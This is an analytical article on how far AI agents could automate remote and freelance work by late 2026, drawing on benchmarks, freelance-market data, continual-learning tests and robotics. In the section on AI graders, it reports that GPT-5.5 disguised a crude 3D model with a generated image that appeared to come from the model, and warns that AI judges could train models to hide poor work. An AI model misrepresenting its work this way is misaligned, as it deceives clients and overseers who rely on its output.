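Part of the rise comes from better tools and bigger budgets. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, an agent could originally spend at most $30 on each project. For the three newest models, the Center for AI Safety raised the limit to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. Each model worked for up to 24 hours on a virtual computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent, the critic, inspected the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the critic accepted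 it or the budget ran out.

The models, tools and budgets all changed together, so the results don't show how much of the rise from 4% to 16% came from better models alone. The step from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 is the clearest evidence that the models improved, since both used the same tools and critic. But Fable's budget was three times as large, which bought less than three times as much work because Fable's prices were higher.

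At those prices, AI isn't always cheaper than a person. If every project cost the full $150 to run with Fable, each accepted result would cost about $950, compared with the $633 the average freelancer charged. The $950 figure is an upper limit, because most projects finished below the cap. A client could save money by giving AI only the projects it is likely to complete, but would need to know which those are.

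Scale Labs' leaderboard for the Remote Labor Index, as of July 23, 2026, still has Fable 5 at the top and has no entry for later models such as GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.2. Epoch AI's catalogue of benchmarks labels the index "Not enough info", so Epoch has not reached a verdict on its quality. All but 10 of the index's projects are secret, which keeps the answers out of training data but makes the test harder for outsiders to check.

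### Which projects succeed, and how the others fail

AI's early successes were mostly in audio, images and writing. Mazeika and colleagues found that agents matched or beat professionals at some jobs, such as making sound effects for a retro video game, separating a singer's voice from the music, and designing logos and advertisements. They also did well at writing reports, collecting data from websites and programming interactive charts. These were small jobs, and the six accepted projects by the agent Manus were worth $1,720 in total, about $287 each, which is less than half the average project price.

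Six successes are too few to estimate a success rate for each of 23 fields, and even Fable's 38 average fewer than two per field. That is too little evidence to rank all the fields, but it supports a rough division between work that is mainly text, code, sound or a single image and work that requires a set of precise, consistent visual files.

Mazeika and colleagues also sorted the failures, using the graders' comments from about 400 evaluations of the 2025 agents. Some results had more than one fault:

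- 45.6% were of poor quality, such as childlike drawings made of basic shapes or voice-overs that sounded robotic.
- 35.7% were incomplete, such as an eight-second video where the client had asked for eight minutes.
- 17.6% had corrupt, empty or unusable files.
- 14.8% were inconsistent, such as a house that changed appearance from one view to the next.

Missing and corrupt files should be the easiest faults to fix, because a simple program can check whether a file opens or how long a video lasts. Poor quality is harder to fix, and examples the Center for AI Safety published in July suggest that it was then the main problem. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. Fable's ring was much better than earlier attempts, but its rounded prongs, the small claws that hold the stone, looked carelessly made. Another client wanted a floor plan and realistic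 pictures of a redesigned bathroom. Fable's plan was the most accurate of the AI attempts, but not good enough to accept.

### Projects that take people longer are no harder for AI

The Center for AI Safety also used the July results to test whether AI fails more often at projects that take people longer, an assumption behind METR's time horizons. Instead, success rates were flat or rose slightly as the human time increased.

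AI could not do some work that professionals do quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, but it took only minutes on other work that takes a person hours, such as digital art or programming. The MIT study of written tasks also found that AI performance dropped only slightly on longer tasks, so METR's steep decline may be typical of software rather than of remote work in general.

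Forecasters can't use METR's time-horizon chart alone to predict how much freelance work AI can automate, because a one-hour music transcription can be harder for AI than a 40-hour program. Recent models can finish software tasks that take a person a working week, which is longer than the average project in the index. If difficulty depended mainly on how long a project takes a person, these models should complete well over half of the projects. The flat pattern is based on few successes, however, and could change as models complete more projects.

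### AI graders overrate AI work

Grading by hand is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace the human graders. The judge opened both sets of files and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted its strictness until its overall pass rate for four earlier models matched the human figure of 3.3%. They then tried it on two newer models:

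| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models almost correctly, so it can help researchers track relative progress. But it would be dangerous to use as a quality check, because at least 56% of the work it accepted from Opus 4.8 was unacceptable to human graders.

GPT-5.5 made a crude, misshapen 3D model of a bathroom, but used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that appeared to come from the model. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the shapes. An AI judge that can't use the software reliably will miss the same faults as the AI that did the work. Adjusting the judge using work from weaker AI models didn't help, because their mistakes were easier to see. Developers who used such a judge in training could teach an AI to disguise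 poor work with convincing pictures.

### Epoch's tests on its own work

Freelance projects come with a complete brief, whereas employees often have to find out what their colleagues want. Epoch AI's tests come closer to that kind of work. In February 2026, Anson Ho spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI to do each of three tasks from his job, and estimated when AI would have an even chance of succeeding on its first try. His article for Epoch AI gives these results:

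| Task | What the AI did | Even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | Made a working site with wrong predictions and missing features | Late 2027 |
| Write an article about supplied survey results | Left so many small errors that Ho preferred to start again | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article onto two websites | Copied the text to one site but invented the footnotes | Mid-2028 |

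Ho expected AI to master the website before the publishing, even though the website would take a person several days and the publishing takes him about two hours. One AI agent struggled to copy and paste from Google Docs and began reading the article from screenshots instead. Another moved its cursor over the button that would have sent a garbled version of the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

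Ho didn't try hard to improve the results, because he wanted to see how AI would do in his normal working conditions. Someone with better instructions and tools might have got better results. The computer-use failures are the most likely to be out of date, since OpenAI reports much better scores for GPT-6 Astra.

In October, Epoch followed this with a larger set of tests, the Epoch Automation Reports. Mantell and Stewart list five areas of work: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Epoch graded the work against the rubrics it would apply to an employee. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met an average of 65% of the requirements. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even with well-defined tasks.

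By mid-November the scores were further apart. Hong found that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two models were roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two of the Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, but fell short of the employee standard. In research work, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

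If the October and November rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points in less than a month. The tests are small and come from a single employer, and research design may be harder to hand over than most office work. Epoch may also set higher standards for its charts and reports than a client who just needs something usable.

### Why 65% of a rubric is still a failed task

A rubric gives credit for each requirement separately, but an employer needs work that meets all the essential ones. A report with accurate data, clear writing and the right length can still be useless because its main conclusion is wrong. Hong and colleagues write that if an employee had submitted any of the October results, Epoch would reject it or send it back for changes.

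If a task has ten essential requirements and AI meets each one 65% of the time, independently of the others, it completes only about 1% of tasks. At 82% it completes 14%, and at 95% it completes 60%. Real mistakes tend to cluster in the same tasks, so the true completion rates would be higher, but rubric scores can still rise a lot before AI completes many tasks.

A test of sales work by the software vendor Rox shows the same gap. Most of the leading models scored about 85% to 91% on average across 36 tasks, but EconoTimes' *Rox’s Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%* (2026) reports that they fully completed only about 30% of the work. Ten of the 49 models tested never fully completed a task. Rox has a commercial interest in the subject, but its results match the pattern Epoch found.

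An AI that does two-thirds of a task may save two-thirds of the time if its mistakes are easy to find and quick to fix, but otherwise it may save none. Ho gave Claude around forty comments on his article over two rounds of feedback. Claude fixed some problems but introduced others, and Ho decided that rewriting the article would be easier than correcting it.

The savings are much larger once people no longer have to routinely fix the AI's work. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from its tests once Fable 5.1 could usually do it. That task was narrow and had a clear result, and a person can see at a glance whether the chart is right.

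If researchers remove each task that AI learns to do, Epoch's average score describes only the work that remains difficult. The average could stay at 65% for years while AI took over more and more of Epoch's work. A count of the tasks that staff have handed over would measure automation better.

### Why models match professionals on GDPval

GDPval seems to contradict all of this. OpenAI built it from the work of people in 44 mostly digital occupations across nine sectors. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* gives the example of a formal report to a police chief about buying new rifles. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's, as the graders of the Remote Labor Index do.

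Ho notes that GPT-5.2 matched the professionals soon after the test appeared. The same model completed 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Because both results come from one model, the gap must be due to differences between the tests.

GDPval and the index differ most in the kind of work they include. GDPval contains many reports, spreadsheets and presentations, which suit a model trained mainly on text and code. Much of the freelance work in the index involves 3D models, animation, audio or architectural drawings. AI also did well on index projects that consisted mainly of writing or producing a single image.

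The size of the assignment also matters. GDPval splits a job into separate tasks, so someone else has already decided that the department needs the police report, what it is for, who will read it and what it should cover. The index uses whole commissions, which may require a dozen files that have to be consistent with one another. Long projects in the index were no harder than short ones, so the number of parts that have to fit together probably matters more than how long the project takes.

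Missing context explains less of this gap than one might expect, because both tests provide the instructions and files the work requires. It matters more in office work. At Epoch, for example, models had to work out the house style from examples and decide which results were worth reporting, as a new employee would.

Neither GDPval nor the index lets a client ask for changes. This could make AI look worse than it is, since many freelancers also need a second attempt. Mollick's poetry website improved quickly once he commented on it, but comments made Ho's article worse in some ways. Revision helps most when the client can see what is wrong and the AI can fix it without breaking something else.

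GDPval is good evidence that AI can produce many of the documents professionals produce. It is much weaker evidence about whether an employer could do without the professional, who also decides which documents to write and checks that they are right.

### The skills that stop AI finishing

Many of the failures come from agents' inability to check visual work. Mazeika and colleagues found that agents often couldn't tell whether their work was correct, especially in architecture, games and web design, where someone has to look at the result from several angles or try it out. No simple test can detect that a ring looks cheap or that a button is in an awkward place. Fable 5.1's cluttered chart for Epoch was the same kind of failure.

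To check a 3D model, an agent has to be able to use the software. In 2025, GPT-5 completed four projects in the index when it worked by typing commands, but only two when it could operate a desktop with a mouse and keyboard. These numbers are too small to prove much, but the Center for AI Safety still considered computer use the agents' weakest skill in July 2026. GPT-6 Astra's higher scores on ordinary desktop software are encouraging. Agents may take longer to learn specialised animation or engineering programs, which have many more controls and fewer examples to learn from.

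Other failures come from poor judgment about what the client needs, which can make even a correct answer bad professional work. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work, describes a client who moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly answered that either date would let her exclude up to $250,000 of profit from tax, but didn't mention that she would lose this benefit if the sale slipped past August 2027. A good accountant would have warned her without being asked. Surge AI has a commercial reason to publicise such gaps.

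AI agents are also bad at noticing their own mistakes. The Center for AI Safety found that they were too optimistic about their work and rarely examined it critically, so the center added a separate critic. In Epoch's November tests, models preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent with this bias won't make good use of a second attempt, because it judges its first to be good enough.

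This last weakness makes the others worse. People also draw bad charts and misuse software, but they usually notice and try again. An AI that could reliably recognise bad work could keep revising until the result was good. The improvement from adding a critic suggests that this already works to some extent. But the critic didn't prevent GPT-5.5 from delivering its fake bathroom picture, probably because the critic had the same trouble with 3D software.

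The failure counts don't show which of these skills matters most, because they record flaws in the finished work, not what caused them. A poor video might come from bad taste, clumsy editing or the AI not watching the result. Researchers could find out by helping the AI with one skill at a time and counting how many more projects it completes. For example, a person could operate the software on the AI's instructions.

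### What the market shows

Tests measure whether AI can match a professional, but clients may accept lower quality. Someone who needs a simple poster might choose a slightly worse one that is free and arrives in a minute. AI could therefore reduce the demand for freelancers well before it scores highly on the Remote Labor Index.

Demand seems to be falling in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers and about 2.3 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that they found demand fell by about 7% in the most exposed categories.

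A freelancer's profile, education, work history and ratings also became about 7.8% less useful for predicting whom clients would hire, while the hourly rate became more useful. One explanation is that AI helps weaker freelancers produce acceptable work, which gives clients less reason to pay for experience.

Other figures show larger declines. The number of writing projects posted on Upwork fell by 32% in 2025, and the number of translation projects by 20%, according to data from the analytics company Vollna, reported by the Chinese business site Huxiu in *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). Upwork said in early 2026 that AI was reducing contracts worth $500 or less.

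Entry-level postings fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, but the whole market fell by 19.1%, so AI's effect on beginners can't account for all of the drop. Relative to the market, entry-level postings fell by about 13%. Some clients may also have moved to other platforms or cut their spending for reasons unrelated to AI.

AI also creates freelance work. *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI with Upwork, found that clients were asking for AI in more kinds of work and combining tasks in new ways. AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. OpenAI and Upwork both benefit if people believe that AI brings freelancers more work. In one part of this market, generative AI and creative production, Huxiu reports that the number of contracts rose by 90% in a year but average income per contract fell by 13%. The larger budgets and the falling income can both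 be true if AI projects pay more than other projects but competition for them is growing.

Evidence from freelancing doesn't transfer directly to ordinary jobs. A client who no longer needs a freelancer doesn't post the next project, but an employer has to decide what to do with someone who still performs other tasks. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), which covers 921 occupations and 148 million US jobs, found no simple pattern of displacement in the early evidence. It notes that customers may want to deal with a person, that institutions may need someone to be accountable, and that lower prices can increase demand. OpenAI published it in April, before the July jump in the Remote Labor Index, so it can't show how employers have responded to later models.

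## Is AI still weak at long projects and at learning on the job?

Unlike a freelancer, whose work ends when the client accepts the files, an employee keeps track of projects for months and usually gets better at them. "Long-horizon planning", which people often cite as AI's weakness when they doubt it can do this, covers three different abilities, and AI has made much more progress in some than in others.

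The best models can now stay on track through software projects that take people weeks, but they are still weak at choosing a plan when the goal is vague. Their ability to learn from experience changed most during 2026. In July, leading models got no better at a complex board game with practice, but by late in the year a few improved almost as much as people do. Tests of such learning still last hours or days, whereas people learn a job over months.

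### Three abilities behind "long-horizon planning"

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to organise its annual conference. The agent would need three abilities. The first is staying coherent. In week eight, the agent must still take into account that the company ruled out Fridays and that one deposit is already paid. The second is planning towards a vague goal. If the company says "make it better than last year", the agent must work out what would count as better, and change course if ticket sales show that it guessed wrong. The third is learning from experience, so that the tenth conference runs more smoothly than the first.

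An agent can have one of these abilities without the others. It could keep perfect records and still follow a bad plan for eight weeks, or run one conference well and then start the next from scratch.

METR's time horizons measure the length of task a model can complete, but they don't distinguish between causes of failure. A model might fail an eight-hour task because it lost track of an early decision, chose a poor approach or kept repeating a mistake.

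### Staying on track for weeks

The best test of coherence is MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR. Mantell and Stewart explain that a model must rebuild 25 programs, including cryptography tools and interpreters for programming languages, without seeing their source code or getting human help. Some have tens of thousands of lines of code, and the hardest would take an engineer without AI weeks to months.

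Many software benchmarks limit spending to $1 to $10 per task, but one MirrorCode run cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days. As of July, Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score, 56%, equivalent to 14 of the 25 programs. Models have since improved so much at software that this score probably understates what they can do now.

The solve rate is better evidence of coherence than the 19 days, because an agent can also run for 19 days without making progress. A reader commenting under the newsletter objects that even the solve rate overstates AI's ability, because most of the programs are collections of standard functions that a model can write one at a time, with many examples in its training data. A model might then succeed with a good to-do list and little understanding of the whole program. It can also check its version against the original program, whereas the conference organiser has no finished conference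 to use as a reference.

Models also seem to have become better at staying coherent over long conversations. Latent Space, which had early access to GPT-6 Astra, reported that it stayed coherent over billions of tokens (word fragments) in a single thread. OpenAI says that earlier models sometimes treated a message sent partway through a task as a new goal and dropped the original request, but that Astra adds the new requirement to the original task and continues.

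Coherence no longer lags much in software, where the best evidence is MirrorCode and METR's finding that recent models can finish week-long tasks. There is less evidence for other work, but AI did no worse on the longer freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index than on the shorter ones, so length doesn't seem to be the main problem there either.

### Planning when the goal is vague

MirrorCode and most games have fixed targets. Models have become good at planning towards such targets, even complicated ones. In the strategy game Slay the Spire, the best models now win up to 20% of runs at the hardest setting, according to Chen's *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (2026).

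AI can also revise a plan well when it gets frequent, detailed scores. *EdgeBench* (2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance's AI research group, Seed, describes an agent running GPT-5.5 that had 12 hours to reproduce the published analysis of the first gravitational-wave detection. The agent submitted 224 versions, of which only 27 improved its best score by at least 0.1 points. The judge scored each part of the analysis separately, which showed that the agent's estimate of how the two black holes moved was holding down its score. The agent then concentrated on that part and raised its score from 64 to 89 in 17 submissions.

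A vague assignment doesn't come with scores like these, which may help explain why no model met Epoch's standard for employees in Hong's office trial. Another Epoch test had a similar result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers its title question with an early "no".

Planning towards a vague goal therefore still lags. The best evidence is Epoch's office trial, although it covers only one employer. The gravitational-wave example suggests that models are much better at changing a plan than at recognizing, without a score, that it needs changing.

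### The case that learning on the job is the main obstacle

Continual learning is a system's ability to keep improving from experience after its developers have finished training it. Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, argued that companies couldn't use AI as they use employees mainly because it lacked this ability. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays for his podcast. He rated their work five out of ten and had no good way to improve it.

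The models improved within a session. After Patel replaced a bad paragraph with his own, their suggestions for the next one were often good. But when the session ended, they lost what they had learned about his taste. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes about it. His human editors, by contrast, became very good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked.

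Learning on the job could matter more than a worker's initial ability. Suppose an AI's drafts always need 30 minutes of correction, while a new employee's drafts need 60 minutes at first but 10% less each week. After seven weeks, the employee's drafts need less correction than the AI's, and after six months they need only about four minutes.

AI workers also improve when developers release better models. If a new model cut the AI's correction time to 15 minutes in week seven, the employee would not overtake it again until week 14. But a generally better model still has to learn this employer's preferences.

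Patel estimated that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would have disappeared. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had argued on Patel's podcast that even if progress stalled, companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar job.

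### Could memory or retraining be enough?

One reply to Patel is that a model doesn't need to learn the way humans do if it can look back at everything that has happened. A model's context window is the text it can take into account at once. *EdgeBench* tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks with context windows of 200,000 and one million tokens, and let both versions save files and notes. The version with the larger window scored 5.8 points higher out of 100 after two hours and 4.4 points higher after 12, a steady but modest benefit for a window five times as large.

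When the context window fills up, the agent has to replace old text with a summary. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, often undid an improvement afterward because the summary left out the reason for it. He expects summaries to work even less well outside programming, where less of the relevant experience is in text.

Another reply is that developers can retrain models cheaply. Suppose a job has 100 small parts, and each needs 50 training tasks at $1,000 apiece, which is within the range that developers pay. The total is $5 million. That is far too much to spend on replacing one podcast editor, but it comes to $50 per worker in an occupation of 100,000. Retraining can therefore teach models skills that many employers need, but it is a poor way to teach them one employer's habits.

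*Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that if models will soon learn on the job, paying for practice environments now is pointless, and that if they won't, AGI is not close. But a developer that expects models to learn on the job in three years could still sensibly pay for training now, because customers want the skills today.

Zvi Mowshowitz objects on different grounds in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, arguing that AI could transform the economy without continual learning because people would build their work around what the models can do. He is right about many tasks. For example, a firm that wants 10,000 invoices checked only needs the last one checked as well as the first. Patel's argument is stronger for an AI meant to be a drop-in remote worker, which has to fit into an existing job.

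### Learning within a single long task

*EdgeBench* measures how much agents improve as they work. Its 134 tasks include 39 in science and machine learning, 36 in software and 19 in professional work such as finance and law. The rest are optimisation problems, formal mathematics and games. Human experts spent an average of 57 hours on each task, and up to 320. Each agent works for at least 12 hours. It can run its own tests at any time and submit its work to a judge that scores it against hidden criteria.

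Five models each had three attempts at every task. Opus 4.8 did best, averaging 39.0 points after two hours and 51.3 after 12. GPT-5.5 reached 48.4, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the weakest of the five, reached 31.0. These results are from July and include none of today's leading models.

Progress on a single task was erratic, but the average over all tasks followed a smooth curve:

*S*(*t*) = *S*ₘₐₓ / (1 + (*t*ₘᵢ𝒹 / *t*)^*β*)

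Here *S*(*t*) is the best score so far after *t* hours, *S*ₘₐₓ is the ceiling, *t*ₘᵢ𝒹 is the time to reach half the ceiling, and *β* sets how sharply the score rises. According to ByteDance, the curve has this shape because each solved part of a problem helps with the parts next to it. Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow at the end because little remains within its reach.

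Fitting the formula to Opus 4.8's published scores gives a ceiling of about 55 points, and the model reached half of that in under an hour. On that curve, working for another 12 hours would add less than two points. Levelling off within a day suggests a weakness at long projects, although some of these tasks may be too hard for the model however long it works.

An agent's best score can rise without any learning, because more attempts give it more chances to get lucky. ByteDance therefore tested Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks in two ways, each totaling 12 hours. In one continuous run, it scored 43.0. In six separate two-hour runs that each started from scratch, its best results averaged 36.1. The 6.9-point difference is good evidence that the model used its experience.

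Newer models also learn faster. On 18 tasks where all the models started at about 7 points, GPT-5.5 (released in April 2026) gained roughly eight times as many points in two hours as GPT-5-Codex (released in September 2025). ByteDance estimates that this learning speed doubles about every three months, matching the fastest-improving skills in METR's comparison.

But ByteDance chose tasks with plenty of feedback and left out those that depend mainly on vision, such as operating desktop software. The results show that AI can learn during a project when its work is scored repeatedly, but not whether it improves from one project to the next, because each agent started every task from scratch.

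### Learning a board game by playing it again

Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether models carry experience over from one attempt to the next. They repeatedly play part of *Earthborne Rangers*, a little-known card-based board game, and can score up to 21 objectives. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours. The models get the rules and may write notes, which are their main way of remembering earlier games.

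Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported the first results in July. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played the game 30 times without improving, and all three stayed far below the 20 objectives an expert human scored.

The models kept making the same tactical mistakes. In this game, taking "fatigue" uses up a player's cards and ends the day sooner. The expert took about 0.6 fatigue per round and random play took 3.5, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both took 2.1. The two models therefore had about 8 rounds a day to score in, compared with the expert's 15.

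The models also experimented too little. Before each game, players choose a deck of cards, and the best deck may be able to score twice as much as the worst. Only the last 20% of games counted, so the models could have used the rest to try many of the 32 broad types of deck. Instead, each model used its favourite type in at least half of its practice games. Even a guide with expert advice added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, although a more detailed guide later helped more.

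The results changed in September with GPT-6 Astra, though not mainly because it learned from practice. According to Epoch AI, it got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. This was legitimate play, since the best human player had used the same card. But the card let the player skip much of the fatigue and travel that make the game a useful test, and Epoch has since banned the card.

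Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* separates learning from initial skill by comparing a model's score after ten playthroughs with its score when it has only two and must do its best from the start. In July the difference was negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October several leading models gained 2 or 3 objectives from the extra practice, and Claude Opus 5.5 gained 5 in one version of the test.

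The newest results are better still. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. The human comparison comes from 13 people who completed an experiment in July and August. Epoch measured their learning by comparing their first two games with their last two. That may exaggerate how much people learned, because they knew the early games didn't count.

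The test may also understate what AI can learn. Generality Labs, which audited it for Epoch, found that models left contradictions in their notes and wrote down anecdotes instead of strategy. The auditors suggested making the models reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch refused because it wants to know, as an employer would, whether models do this unprompted.

### ARC-AGI-3 and how fast a slow skill can catch up

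ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation, shows how abruptly such a skill can improve. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on whether the player finishes and on how few actions they need. People can solve all the games.

AI could do almost nothing in them when the test came out in March 2026. Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models* lists four leading models, all scoring below 0.4%. GPT-5.5, released in April, scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The later scores in the table come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

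| Model | Date in 2026 | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (best of the four at launch) | March | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.6 | July 9 | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2 | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 10 | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | November 17 | 100% |

Astra scored 99.9% in a setup that preserved both its notes and its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup preserves only the notes a model writes, and Astra's best score there was 62.7%. The gap was wider when Astra used little reasoning, at 98.0% against 17.5%. This supports Patel's view that written notes leave out a lot, but it also shows that developers can fix part of the problem without inventing a new way of learning.

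Astra's result looks like real learning in several respects. ARC Prize ran the test itself on games it doesn't publish, so Astra couldn't have memorised the solutions. The score also didn't come from OpenAI, whereas the company's launch figures did, and Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reported that it revised some of them. With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to need fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games. Models from Google and Anthropic reached similar scores within about two months.

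But keeping the games secret doesn't stop a developer from training a model on thousands of similar ones. Some cheaper models still do very badly. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scores 81.7% on the previous ARC test, which uses static puzzles, and 2.55% on this one. That pattern could mean that the leading companies trained their models specifically for this kind of test, or that the ability appears only in the strongest models.

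EBR-bench is better evidence of whether Astra can learn from experience in general. Astra had nearly perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 in September, yet Ou doesn't list it among the first models to improve substantially at the board game. A general ability to learn from experience would probably have shown up in both. Astra more likely became very good at working out the rules of small, predictable games, which is a real but narrower skill. ARC Prize itself says the test doesn't represent the complexity of the real world and that Astra's score doesn't make it AGI.

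In May, the scores showed no progress since launch, but four months later the test was nearly solved. Whichever explanation is right, flat scores near zero are therefore poor evidence that a skill will stay slow to improve, at least when developers can have AI practise it on a computer.

### From games to a job

An employee's tools and colleagues change over time, unlike the rules of a game. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* tests how agents handle some of this change by giving them new tools, instructions and specialist helper agents in stages, across 802 tasks. Agents sometimes became worse at tasks they had already solved, simply because they had more options. In the worst case, performance on earlier tasks fell by 34.7%. Agents that could save what they had learned didn't adapt consistently either.

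AI therefore still lags at learning from experience in ordinary jobs, but the gap has narrowed quickly, and EBR-bench is the best evidence of both how large it was and how much it has recently shrunk. A more convincing test would follow an AI assistant and a new employee through the same job for six months and record how much correction each needed every week. It would have to use the same AI model throughout, so that improvements from a new release weren't mistaken for learning on the job.

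If AI does become good at learning on the job, it could quickly overtake people because, as Patel points out, copies of a model could pool what they learn. In one year, 1,000 copies doing the books for different clients could gain 1,000 years of experience between them, while a human bookkeeper would gain one. Clients might not allow their private records to be shared, but general lessons, such as how to spot a duplicate invoice, would be easier to pass on.

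## Does slow progress in robotics delay the automation of remote work?

AI needs only a computer to do bookkeeping, but it would also need robotic hands to do plumbing. Robots are still much worse than people at handling unfamiliar objects, although by one measure they improved more in the autumn of 2026 than in the year before.

Slow progress in robotics doesn't directly delay the automation of remote work, which doesn't require robots. It does limit the automation of jobs that mix desk work with physical work. It matters most for the economy as a whole, because physical work becomes the scarce input when desk work is cheap.

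### What robots could do in February 2026

Robots' ability to move around has improved much faster than their ability to handle objects. In April 2026, a humanoid robot ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50:26, almost seven minutes faster than the human record, according to Physics World. As of February, no general-purpose robot had made pasta or a salad, according to *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026).

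The ratings cover 14 tasks and include only robots that perceive, decide and act without human control. This excludes most industrial robots, which follow a script or have a human operator.

| Setting | Task | Stage | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | Moving items of varying weight and fragility | Commercial use | Over 99% reliable in warehouses, at close to human speed or faster |
| Industry | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | Validated in the lab | About 95% accurate for an hour, four times slower than a worker |
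| Industry | Connecting cables inside a PC | Significant limits | Four kinds of rigid plug inserted without failures, at 27 seconds each, but never inside a PC |
| Industry | Inserting small objects, such as keys | Significant limits | Opened a lockbox and a door, five times slower than a person |
| Industry | Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research | Positioned planks while a person drove the screws |
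| Home | Folding laundry | Validated in the lab | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans |
| Home | Tidying a bedroom | Validated in the lab | Worked in unfamiliar homes, but often not on the first try |
| Home | Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits | Different robots loaded a dishwasher and wiped counters, but none did the whole job |
| Home | Watering plants | Significant limits | Spilled water and poured it on leaves |
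| Home | Taking out the trash | Significant limits | Carried a bag, but never took one from an indoor bin or closed it |
| Home | Cooking simple meals | Early research | Cooked ingredients that people had already peeled and cut |
| Navigation | Inspecting things underwater | Commercial use | Works at depths of up to 300 metres |
| Navigation | Delivering food | Pilot | Paid deliveries in small zones of a few cities |
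| Navigation | Carrying a person through a building | Pilot | Autonomous wheelchairs at Narita Airport in Japan |

Navigation tolerates larger errors than handling objects does. A robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it grasps a glass. Warehouse picking works because the firm can arrange the building around the robot.

Rivière and Denain consider the main bottleneck to be transfer, the ability to cope with objects, places and tasks that differ from those in training. Most demonstrations involve one set of objects in one place, so a robot that can turn one key may fail with another. Much of the evidence also comes from videos by the robots' manufacturers, who choose what to show.

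Robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people, but this matters less because they can work longer hours. A robot that takes four times as long as a person but runs 20 hours a day, seven days a week, does 35 hours' worth of human work a week, close to a full-time job. A household robot can also work while its owner is out.

### Unfamiliar homes and real customers

Physical Intelligence has some of the best evidence of transfer. In a home that was new to it, the company's π0.6 model folded 50 items it had never seen. In February the company tried the model at a commercial laundry, where the robot ran without human help 92% of the time, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). At that rate, a robot would need help for about 38 minutes of an eight-hour shift, and one person could look after up to 12 robots if no two needed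 help at the same time. In a warehouse, the same model packaged 165 items an hour.

Physical Intelligence's robots also succeeded at household challenges that their designer had meant to be too hard for current robots. He had expected turning a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of touch, but the robots learned both from demonstrations, using only cameras. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it in months*, he said he had "wildly underestimated" what such simple equipment could do. Still, Rivière and Denain report a success rate of only about 52% across these challenges, and the company didn't show the robots opening other locks.

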